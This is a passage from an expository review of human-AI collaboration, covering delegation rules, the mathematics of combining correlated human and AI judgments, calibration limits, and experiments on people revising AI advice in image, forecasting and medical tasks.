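People can also delegate without judging each case. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, people wrote keyword rules for when a model could act on abusive comments. The system reported a comment if it contained one of the keywords and the model predicted that it was toxic. This requires different knowledge from the image experiments, because the rule writers had to find out where the model was reliable. They could do this by searching for a word, reading the comments that contained it and checking the model's predictions against their own judgment.

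The researchers recruited 240 people from Mechanical Turk and analysed results from 234. Half worked with Wikipedia comments like those the model was trained on, and half with Reddit comments, on which the model was much less accurate. Each participant wrote at least ten rules. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw explanations of them. A comparison group wrote rules that report every comment containing a keyword and don't involve a model. Many Reddit moderators already use rules of this kind.

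The measure was precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. On both websites, the model had significantly higher precision with the rules than alone. With the rules, it also had higher precision than keywords alone on Wikipedia comments, but not on Reddit comments. The model was unreliable on Reddit, where only 58% of the comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic really were.

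The word "you" shows how a rule and a model can complement each other. On Wikipedia, a rule that let the model act on comments containing "you" worked well, because the model was good at telling when the word was part of an attack. A keyword filter for "you" alone would be useless, because it would report nearly every comment addressed to someone.

Explanations had mixed effects. A list of the words the model relied on most often helped people write rules faster. On Reddit, however, people who saw the list wrote sets of rules with lower overall precision than people who saw only predictions. They seem to have copied words from the list without checking whether the model used them well. A common swear word was a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but a poor one on Reddit, where people also use it in friendly conversation.

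These results show that untrained people can delegate usefully when they can check the AI's work beforehand. They don't show that people can divide all the work well, because no one handled the comments outside the rules. High precision is also easier when a system reports fewer comments. The study did account for coverage with a score that subtracted false reports from correct ones, and on Wikipedia the rules with a model beat plain keywords on that score too. A platform trying to catch as much abuse as possible would still need another way to handle the remaining comments.

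### Human skill under delegation

All of the comparisons above depend on how well people handle the cases they end up with. In the image experiments, the AI's advantage as a delegator was based on answers from people who were classifying every image. Patrick Hemmer and co-workers tested delegation by an AI in a 2023 experiment with 196 participants. They found that people did better on the cases the AI had delegated to them and were more satisfied with the task. According to Spitzer and colleagues, Hemmer's team traced both effects to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task well.

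People may score higher on cases the AI delegates to them for two reasons. The AI may pick cases that suit their existing skills, or they may work better on a case because the AI gave it to them, for instance because they feel more capable and try harder. Higher self-efficacy does not show which explanation is correct, since people who receive cases that suit them will also feel more capable.

The difference matters for anyone who trains a deferral rule on old records. Suppose radiologists working alone were right on 80% of a certain kind of scan, and the model is right on 83%. The rule will leave these scans to the model. But if radiologists would be right on 86% of the scans the system picked out for them, the rule is sending them too few. By contrast, the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did worse on cases the AI left to them, so a rule trained on their unaided work would send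 them too many.

A hospital can check whether radiologists' accuracy changes under delegation by comparing their answers after delegation begins with unaided answers to the same kinds of scan. It would also have to send radiologists a random sample of the scans that the rule assigns to the model. Otherwise it could not tell whether they had become better at reading those scans.

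## When combining two judgments improves on both

As in the house-price example, the average of two estimates can be closer to the truth than either one. Whether it does better over a whole task depends on how large each member's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated.

### The best weights for two estimates

Suppose neither the human nor the AI tends to estimate too high or too low on average. Let $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_A$ be the spreads (standard deviations) of their errors, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors. It is 1 if the errors rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one member tends to be too high when the other is too low. If the team gives weight $w$ to the human's estimate and $1-w$ to the AI's, its average squared error, or variance, is

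$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_H^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_A^2+2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight on the human:

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_A^2-\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A}{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_A^2-2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A}.$$

Suppose the AI is the more accurate member. If weights cannot be negative, the team can beat the AI only when $w^*$ is above zero, which requires

$$\rho<\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_H}.$$

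For a combination of two judgments to improve on both, the correlation between their errors must be below the ratio of the smaller error spread to the larger. If the human and the AI are equally accurate, combining their judgments helps whenever that correlation is below 1. The less accurate the human is compared with the AI, the less correlated their errors must be.

In the table, the AI's errors have a spread of 1 and the human's have a spread of 2, so the variance is 1 for the AI alone and 4 for the human alone.

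| Correlation of errors | Best non-negative weight on the human | Variance with that weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 29% | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Suppose the AI's errors have a variance of 1 and the human's have a variance of 4. If the errors are independent, the best weight on the human's judgment is one fifth, which lowers the combined variance to 0.8, while equal weights raise it to 1.25. Any weight on the human between zero and twice the best one improves on the AI alone, so here the weight must be below 40%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, no weighting improves on the AI alone.

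A less accurate partner can therefore be more useful. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes this point about teams of forecasters. If the human in the example had a spread of only 1.2 but a correlation of 0.8 with the AI, the best weights would lower the variance only to 0.997.

A negative weight can make combining worthwhile even at high correlations. At a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the human a weight of −1/3, and the variance falls to 0.8 again. Errors that both members share tend to be larger in the human's estimate, so when the AI's estimate is below the human's, it is probably still too high. Moving it further down removes part of the shared error. But the team has to know the correlation well, because if it were really 0.5, the same weight would raise the variance to 1.33.

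### Counting the same evidence twice

Errors are correlated when the two members rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models this by having each member average equally reliable clues. The example above fits an AI with eight clues and a human with two. The correlation is 0.5 if the AI has both of the human's clues, 0.25 if it has one, and zero if it has neither. In this model, the correlation is below the critical ratio exactly when the human has at least one clue that the AI lacks.

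In the model, a team also loses accuracy by exchanging only estimates. When the human has one new clue, the best weighted average has a variance of 0.94. Pooling the nine separate clues would lower it to 0.89. People who can discuss the evidence with each other, or question an AI about it, can make gains that a formula for merging two estimates cannot provide.

People may also combine the estimates badly. In laboratory experiments, Enke and Zimmermann found correlation neglect, the habit of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. In the example, someone with this habit would always give the human a weight of one fifth. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance would then be 1.12, higher than the AI's alone. Combining would improve on the AI only at correlations below about 0.31, instead of below 0.5.

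*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a general formula for this loss. Precision is one divided by the variance. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everyone knows before seeing any clues, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ the precisions of the human's and the AI's estimates, and $\omega$ the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The expected squared error of an assisted human who neglects the overlap is

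$$L=\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\omega\,\tau_A}{T^2},\qquad T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A.$$

The first term is what the error would be if the two estimates were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. Assistance beats both the human and the AI working alone when $L$ is lower than either of their errors. The table assumes that $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are equal.

| Share of the AI's clues that the human already has | AI precision at which the assisted human beats both |
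|---|---|
| 45% | Up to 1.55 times the human's |
| 67% | 0.68 to 1.10 times the human's |
| 85% | None |

Even a weak AI helps when the overlap in evidence is below half, but above half it makes the human worse, because the human counts the shared evidence twice and learns little that is new. At the upper limits of the range where combining helps, the AI becomes good enough to do better alone. These limits come entirely from the human's double counting. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse than either member alone, so training people to recognise shared evidence could extend the range in which assistance helps.

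### When nobody knows how good the AI is

The best weights depend on quantities that a user may not know. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a scientist who can easily collect an AI's forecasts for many experiments and compare them with the scientist's own, but lacks the resources to run the experiments and see who was right. Byun and Wilder look for a rule that beats the scientist's own forecasts under every relationship between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the scientist considers possible.

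If the scientist knew the true relationship, any new information in the AI's forecast would help. Without that knowledge, a guaranteed gain requires

$$\gamma<\delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h\mid y)}{\operatorname{Var}(h)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the lowest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that the scientist considers possible, and $\gamma$ is the highest possible covariance between the AI's errors and the scientist's. The fraction is the share of the variation in the scientist's forecasts that is noise. If the errors are independent or negatively correlated, $\gamma$ is at most zero and any positive $\delta$ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the AI's forecasts must track the truth more closely, or the scientist's must be noisier, before the scientist can safely use the AI. For a given $\delta$, the less noise the scientist's forecasts contain, the smaller $\gamma$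 must be.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two of OpenAI's older models, on two data sets. ForecastBench has 7,383 human forecasts of events, and the other data set has forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They also tried prompts meant to make the AI's errors less like people's, such as one that asked for contrarian reasoning. The table compares the best forecast they could make from the human data alone with their cautious combination of human and AI forecasts.

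| Forecasts and prompt | Correlation of errors | Squared error, human data alone | Squared error, combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events, ordinary prompt | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Events, contrarian prompt | 0.498 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Experiments, ordinary prompt | 0.216 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Experiments, contrarian prompt | −0.338 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative, and it brought the largest gain, about 6%, even though it raised the AI's own squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. An AI tuned only for accuracy may therefore not be the best adviser. These gains are measured only against the human forecasts, so they do not show that the team beat both the human and the AI.

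The correlation of 0.963 probably exaggerates how alike the two members' mistakes were. Forecasting errors include the luck of the outcome, which both members share. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, and each member's estimate of that chance is typically off by ten percentage points, independently of the other's. Measured against what actually happened, their errors would have a correlation of

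$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.01}\approx0.96,$$

yet averaging would halve the part of the squared error that comes from misjudgment. There is also something odd about the event data. The raw human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, while someone who always answered 50% could not exceed 0.25. Either these forecasts were remarkably bad or something went wrong in matching them to outcomes.

Another test found a gain from combining judgments even though the AI was less accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares an AI forecasting system with the consensus of prediction markets, where people bet on events. On one set of questions, the AI's error score was 0.1258 and the market's was 0.1106, but an ensemble of the two beat both. If the ensemble was a weighted average, the correlation between the AI's errors and the market's must have been below $\sqrt{0.1106/0.1258}\approx0.94$. When two forecasters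 are almost equally accurate, combining them can help even if their errors are highly correlated.

Adding a second AI may help less than adding a person. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters lowers the error variance by about 15% at a correlation of 0.77 and by 53% at 0.2. The human range comes from other research, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

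The models' errors may also resemble people's. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus forecasters' tendency to forecast too high or too low on each topic had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' tendency. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. But the correlation rests on only five topics and is weak evidence about how a particular person's errors relate to an AI's.

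### Combining labels and confidence

When the answers are categories, Bayes' rule replaces the weights, as in Kerrigan and co-workers' method, which uses a confusion table of the human's past labels. A developer can include the human's confidence by keeping separate rates in the table for "sure" and "unsure" labels.

In the earlier invented example, the model gave 50% to no tumour, 40% to benign and 10% to malignant, the radiologist said "malignant", and the combined answer was benign. Suppose the past "malignant" labels split as follows.

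| True class | "Malignant", sure | "Malignant", unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No tumour | 1% | 4% |
| Benign | 5% | 25% |
| Malignant | 60% | 25% |

If the radiologist is sure, the combined probability that the tumor is malignant is about 71%, so the team's answer is malignant. If the radiologist is unsure, the combined probability that it is benign is about 69%. Separating sure from unsure judgments requires the developer to have enough past cases to estimate twice as many rates.

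Steyvers, Smyth and co-workers published a Bayesian model in 2022 that uses the confidence of both the person and the machine. Smyth explains in UCI News' *UCI researchers develop hybrid human machine framework for building smarter AI* (2022) that earlier research had shown the benefits of combining predictions from several people or from several machines. The model extended this idea to mixed teams. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) examines whether people can still improve on a language model that is more accurate than they are. According to the paper, this requires that each member's confidence tend to be higher when they are right and that the members make different errors.

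The gain can be large when the two sources are independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. After two independent flags, it is 83%. But if the AI flags whomever the doctor flags, the probability is still 6.5% after the second flag.

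### What a combination keeps from each member

Nalisnick and colleagues ask whether a combined probability is still calibrated for the groups of cases that the human and the AI can each tell apart. They assume the AI reports a probability for every class and the human reports only a label.

With the best possible combining rule, the combined probabilities are calibrated within the groups of cases the AI can distinguish, because the rule uses the AI's full output. They are generally not calibrated within the groups the human can distinguish, because the human's label may not record those distinctions. Suppose a radiologist can distinguish patients with a 60% chance of a tumour from patients with a 90% chance, but labels both kinds "tumour", and the AI gives all of them the same output. If the two kinds are equally common, the best combined probability is 75% for everyone. This is right on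 average, but 15 points too high for the first kind of patient and 15 points too low for the second. In a simulation, Nalisnick and colleagues found no calibration error within the AI's groups, but an average error of 9 to 14 percentage points within the human's.

The confusion-table method also keeps the AI's calibration, but only if the human's and the AI's groupings are independent among cases of the same true class. When both members work from the same image, the method can count the same evidence twice, which is correlation neglect in a formula. Suppose an AI has extracted everything the image can reveal and correctly gives a tumour a 70% chance. A radiologist looks at the same image and says "tumour", a label this radiologist has given to 80% of past scans with tumours and 20% of those without. The formula raises the probability to

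$$\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}\approx90\%,$$

although the radiologist has added no information and the right figure is still 70%. A combining rule that learns from past pairs of AI outputs and human labels can avoid this mistake, because the records show how little the label adds once the AI's output is known.

Better calibration of the AI can therefore make the confusion-table method worse. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with 28,997 classifications by 145 people. They varied how well calibrated an image classifier was and combined each version with the human labels. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination.

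A second test used images of skin lesions and simulated humans. One simulated human had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the AI had only the image. In this pairing, the best-calibrated AI did produce the most accurate combination. Another simulated human was an exact copy of the AI's image network, and the combination was then most accurate with the worst-calibrated AI. Because the humans were simulated, the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how much evidence real dermatologists share with an AI.

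Information that only the human has can cause a delegation rule to send cases to the wrong team member, but it does not harm a combination of the two judgments. The human's label carries some of this information into the combined answer, and nobody has to predict in advance when it will matter. A team could carry over more of it by asking for several independent labels on the same case, which would gradually reveal the probabilities behind them.

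### What calibrated probabilities cannot guarantee

The no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues, which limits what fixed rules can guarantee in yes-or-no decisions, rests on four assumptions:

1. Each case has two possible answers, and the score is the share of correct ones.
2. Each member gives a calibrated probability.
3. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a verdict, without using chance or anything else about the case.
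4. The guarantee has to hold for every possible set of cases and calibrated members.

Any rule that is never less accurate than the worst member must then always follow the same member when all the probabilities are strictly between 0% and 100%. The only choice left is which verdict to give when that member's probability is exactly 50%, and that verdict must be the same every time.

The proof builds, for any other rule, a set of cases on which that rule fails. For example, the rule that follows the more confident member fails on the following 17 scans.

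| Number of scans | Human's probability of a tumour | AI's probability of a tumour | Tumour present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 80% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Yes |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | Yes |

The human cannot tell the first two kinds of scan apart, and 2 of those 5 scans show a tumour, so the human's 40% is calibrated. The AI cannot tell the first kind from the third, and 12 of those 15 show a tumour, so the AI's 80% is calibrated. The human makes 2 errors, the AI makes 3, and the rule makes 3. If we add 17 more scans with the human's and the AI's probabilities swapped, the human and the AI each make 5 errors in total, and the rule makes 6. Peng and colleagues construct such a set for any rule that overrules the human at least once and the AI at least once.

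A member who is completely certain can still safely overrule the other, but even 95% confidence is not enough. Other solutions require relaxing the assumptions. Independent errors would make useful guarantees possible, but nobody can simply make a human and an AI err independently. It is more practical to record how often each is right when they disagree, as the designers of learned deferral rules do.

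Scoring the team differently can also help. If the team reports a probability and is scored by squared error, the average of the members' probabilities never does worse than the worst member, though it may do worse than the best. Peng and colleagues leave the question open for tasks with more than two answers.

Members can also exchange predictions more than once. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) studies two parties who see different features of each case and exchange predictions without sharing those features. Its protocol leads them to agree on predictions whose error is competitive with that of the best model in a chosen class of models that use both sets of features. The theorem does not cover this protocol because the answer comes from a sequence of exchanges, not from one fixed function of two probabilities.

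### A sharp limit on correlated errors

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study rules that combine two members' judgments using only their answers and confidence. They conclude that no such rule can beat the better member once the correlation between the members' errors reaches a proposed threshold.

The formulas do not give a usable threshold. For two members with the same accuracy $a$, the threshold is $a^2/(1-a)$. This is 0.5 when both are right half the time, but 3.2 when both are right 80% of the time. A correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues say that the formula is exact only near chance, yet they illustrate the result with members who are right 75% and 80% of the time. Their formula for the team's accuracy also gives an impossible 75% for two members who both toss coins.

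In 4,000 human-AI pairs from ImageNet-16H, the 2,153 pairs below the threshold outperformed their better member by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The other 1,847 did so by 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. This supports the idea that shared errors reduce the gain from combining judgments.

When the members are equally good, the potential gain from combining their judgments shrinks gradually as the correlation between their errors rises. Suppose each bases a yes-or-no judgment on evidence with normally distributed noise, both answers are equally common, and each member is right 80% of the time. Weighing their evidence together would make them right about 88% of the time if the noise were independent, 83% at a correlation of 0.5 and 81% at 0.8. If one member's evidence is weaker, a version of the condition from the start of this section applies. With non-negative weights, combining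 can improve on the stronger member only if the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker member's sensitivity (how well the evidence separates yes from no) to the stronger member's.

### Who should have the last word

In most teams, one member produces an answer and another revises it, rather than using a formula to combine their judgments. This raises the question of who should go last. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) models decisions that pass through several stages, each of which can correct existing errors but also introduce new ones.

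A simple version with two reviewers shows how the model works. Let $r$ be the share of wrong answers that a reviewer corrects and $n$ the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. A reviewer who receives an error rate of $e$ passes on

$$e'=e(1-r)+(1-e)n.$$

Applying this twice in each order shows that the reviewer with the higher ratio $r/n$ should go last, whatever the initial error rate. The last reviewer's mistakes matter more because nobody is left to correct them.

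Suppose 20 of 100 draft reports are wrong. A model corrects 80% of the wrong reports but introduces errors into 4% of the correct ones, a ratio of 20. A radiologist corrects 50% and introduces errors into 1%, a ratio of 50.

| Order | Errors after the first review | Errors after the second review |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then radiologist | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Radiologist, then model | 10.8 | 5.7 |

The radiologist should go last, although the model removes far more errors. *Optimal Integration* finds more generally that the final stage has the highest quality but need not reduce errors the most. People in early stages should put in relatively little effort and focus on catching mistakes, while those in later stages should work harder and focus on not adding any. Zhong also concludes that generative AI is more likely than earlier technology to belong in the final stage, which would save human work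 but leave its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) uncorrected.

The calculation assumes that a reviewer catches the same share of errors no matter who made or missed them. But a radiologist who tends to misread the same scans as the model will overlook many of its errors. If the radiologist corrected only 20% of them, 6.7 errors would remain, barely fewer than the 7.2 the model left.

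## What people do when they revise an AI's answer

People who revise an AI's answer usually do better than they would alone, but often worse than the AI alone. They reject good advice, accept bad advice and, less often, find an answer better than both the AI's and their own.

### House prices and distorted photographs

Hemmer and colleagues tested joint adjustment in two online experiments with 15 cases each. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

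In one experiment, participants estimated the listing prices of family houses. The AI was a random forest, a model that averages the estimates of many decision trees. It used each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Of the 101 participants in the analysis, 53 saw the same data as the AI, and 48 also saw a photograph of the house.

In the other experiment, 144 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as airplane, dog and car. Of these participants, 76 worked with a standard image model and 68 with a complementary model, which was also trained on people's answers so that it would do well on images people find hard.

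The last column of the table gives the gain from always using the better of the two individual answers.

| Condition | Human's error | AI's error | Team's error | Team's gain over the AI | Gain with perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, no photograph | \$251,282 | \$163,080 | \$160,095 | \$2,985 | \$42,995 |
| Houses, photograph | \$200,510 | \$163,080 | \$148,009 | \$15,071 | \$61,970 |
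| Images, standard model | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% | 1.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Images, complementary model | 29.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 12.1 points | 24.8 points |

The team beat the AI in all four conditions, though the small gain without photographs could be due to chance. Even with a photograph, people working alone were much less accurate than the AI, but their revisions improved its estimates by about 9%. In the image experiment, the two models made the same number of errors, and the two groups of people were about equally accurate alone. The team with the complementary model still made 41% fewer errors than the team with the standard one.

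The net collaborative effect was negative in every condition, even though the team beat both individual answers on three houses and three images. For houses, the effect was −\$11,483 without photographs and −\$12,789 with them. For images, it was −1.8 points with the standard model and −9.9 points with the complementary one.

For the images, these figures also reveal where the team's errors came from. The table gives each source as a percentage of all answers.

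| Source of the team's error | Standard model | Complementary model |
|---|---|---|
| The human and the AI were both wrong | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| The human was right but switched to a wrong answer | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| The AI was right but the final answer was wrong | 1.8% | 9.9% |

New correct answers would move a little from the first row to the last, but they were rare. With the standard model, most of the team's errors occurred when the participant's own answer and the AI's were both wrong. When the team erred with the complementary model, the AI had usually given the right answer and the participant had not used it.

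When participants were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer 42% of the time with the standard model and only 11% of the time with the complementary one. The complementary model's different strengths gave people more opportunities to benefit from its corrections, but they missed a larger share of them. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they failed to adopt its answer about 18% of the time with the standard model and about 36% with the complementary one, assuming that they almost never abandoned an answer they shared with the AI.

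### Why perfect choice is out of reach

The teams achieved 7%, 24%, 30% and 49% of the gain from perfect choice, in the order of the first table. These percentages understate how well people did, because much of that gain would have come from luck, as in the earlier coin-tossing example.

Suppose the human's and the AI's errors on house prices are independent and normally distributed around zero, with average sizes $L_H$ and $L_A$. Always using the closer estimate would then reduce the AI's average error by

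$$\sqrt{L_H^2+L_A^2}-L_H.$$

With the errors from the experiment, this comes to about \$48,300 without photographs and \$57,900 with them, close to the actual potentials of \$42,995 and \$61,970. But in this model, no one can tell from a house's features whose estimate is closer, so someone who had to pick one estimate could do no better than follow the AI every time, for a gain of zero.

Averaging could still help. If the human's and the AI's errors had a correlation of about 0.4, the model would reproduce the potential without photographs almost exactly. At that correlation, the best fixed weights would lower the average error by about \$5,700. By this standard, participants achieved about half of the possible improvement, rather than 7% of what had seemed available. The calculation is rough because house prices are skewed and participants differ in skill. Also, no correlation in the model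 quite reproduces the potential with photographs.

### Fifteen cases and many participants

One image out of 15 changes an error rate by 6.7 percentage points, so the 1.9-point gain with the standard model is about 0.3 of an image per person. The significance tests also treat the AI's errors on these 15 images as fixed and account only for differences between participants. They are therefore evidence that other people would beat the AI on these images, but not that the participants would beat it on new ones.

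Hemmer and colleagues drew the houses at random, and the AI's error on them was typical of its error on the whole test set. However, they selected the images so that each model would make four errors, and they also considered how much the two models' errors overlapped. On the full test set, the complementary model was wrong 33.75% of the time and the standard one 26.7%. Selecting images this way helps isolate the effect of different strengths at equal accuracy, but anyone deploying the complementary model would also have to accept its extra errors. The team's ten-point advantage is larger than that seven-point difference, but the selection of images may have increased the advantage.

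An average over participants can also show a gain that no individual had. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a stock-ordering experiment in which people supported by a language model did better than both full automation and people using a conventional optimization tool. It then examines whether individuals gained or weak decision-makers copied the AI while strong ones ignored it.

Suppose an AI scores 75, half of the people score 50 alone, and the other half score 90. If the weaker half copies the AI and the stronger half ignores it, the average rises from 70 to 82.5. This average is also higher than the AI's score, although no one has beaten both the AI and their own score alone. The same process could explain some of the gain with the standard image model, because many participants were probably more accurate than the AI alone. Nobody can observe how the same person would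 have done on the same task both with and without help, but *AI Agents for Inventory Control* derives the minimum share of people who must have benefited.

### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results mainly describe joint adjustment. The table uses Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores. A positive number means the team did better.

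| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| – in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that create open-ended content | +0.19 |
| – where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between this gain and the loss in decision tasks is statistically significant. This difference fits the argument for joint adjustment, because a task with unlimited possible answers leaves more room for a new answer. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest a different reason, that creative work often combines a person's idea with routine filling-in that an AI does well. That would be a division of labour within one piece of work.

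Vaccaro and colleagues use three tasks from one study to illustrate how the results of combining people and AI depend on which is better at the task. The tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AIs. In one task, detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people working with the AI 69%. In another, classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves.

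The figures can be explained without that. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points with hotel reviews and by 9 with birds. The hotel task counts as a failure despite the larger gain, because people started 18 points behind the AI. The averages show the same pattern. When the human was better than the AI, the team's gain over the better member was also its gain over the human, and it averaged 0.46. When the AI was better, the team's gain over the human averaged 0.74, but the team still did worse than the AI. A hospital with a highly accurate model may therefore see its radiologists improve greatly and still get less accurate results by giving them the final say than by using the model alone.

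The newer evidence on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so most of these experiments can't show whether people improved on it. Some entries may be wrong, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies being compared also differed in other ways.

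Poor conditions for learning may explain part of the shortfall. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten studies told participants the correct answers.

| Conditions | Team against the better member |
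|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | +0.12 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 |

Only the loss from explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero, and the gain from explanations with feedback is based on just 24 results. The pattern makes sense, since someone who never learns the outcome can't tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one. The same was true of certainty scores in Taudien and colleagues' study of delegation. But no study in the reanalysis assigned feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

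### Adjustments to sales forecasts

Companies were using people to revise computers' answers long before the current interest in AI. A statistical program forecasts how much of each product will sell, and planners change the forecast if they expect something unusual.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of them, and larger adjustments tended to help more. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found a weaker benefit, with adjustments typically improving the forecasts for just over half of the products.

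The size of an adjustment matters partly because it limits the possible improvement. Changing a forecast by ten units can reduce its error by at most ten units, so small changes can achieve little even when they are right. A planner who makes a large change is also more likely to have a definite reason for it.

Downward adjustments usually improved forecasts, especially when they were large, while upward adjustments were more likely to make them worse. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews a series of studies at a British healthcare company that suggest optimism is a cause. Managers there were good at identifying inaccurate forecasts, and their changes improved accuracy overall but made the forecasts too high on average.

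People who revise a forecast are supposed to contribute information that the program lacks. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners did this effectively. The planners seemed to react to cues that were irrelevant or did little to predict future sales. In the house-price experiment, by contrast, people made good use of the photographs, which were plainly relevant and available for every house, whereas a planner has to judge whether a rumour about a customer matters.

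A company can correct some of these mistakes without removing the planner. Fildes and colleagues improved the adjusted forecasts by debiasing them. The simplest such procedure could subtract the amount by which a planner's past adjustments had overshot. This adds an automatic combination step after the human revision. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) redesigns the planner's part instead, and its method cut the time people spent planning by 38% in an online experiment.

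A company may want to improve profit rather than forecast accuracy. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where an algorithm used forecasts to decide how much stock to hold. Allowing merchants to override the forecasts raised profit by an average of 4.92% over full automation. The data also confirmed that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily bring more profit. For example, running out of a high-margin part can cost more than holding too many cheap ones, even when the two forecast errors are the same size.

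### Physicians with a language model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked on written cases with ordinary reference sources, and some also had access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Access to the model hardly changed the physicians' scores, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

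Language models have helped more with other medical questions. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in which 92 physicians made testing and treatment decisions for five complex cases. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with only conventional resources. Neither this result nor the earlier one comes from a live conversation with a patient. Most randomized studies have used fixed written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study of spoken advice during a simulated consultation.

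Other trials tested what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had received training in AI and could consult a model if they wished. Those whose advice included deliberate errors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the model.

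Whether physicians can improve an answer also depends on how good it already is. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes a test in which physicians edited models' answers to health questions and improved those from September 2024 models. By April 2025, the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians without any editing. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, including its own, but it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

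### Over-reliance and under-reliance

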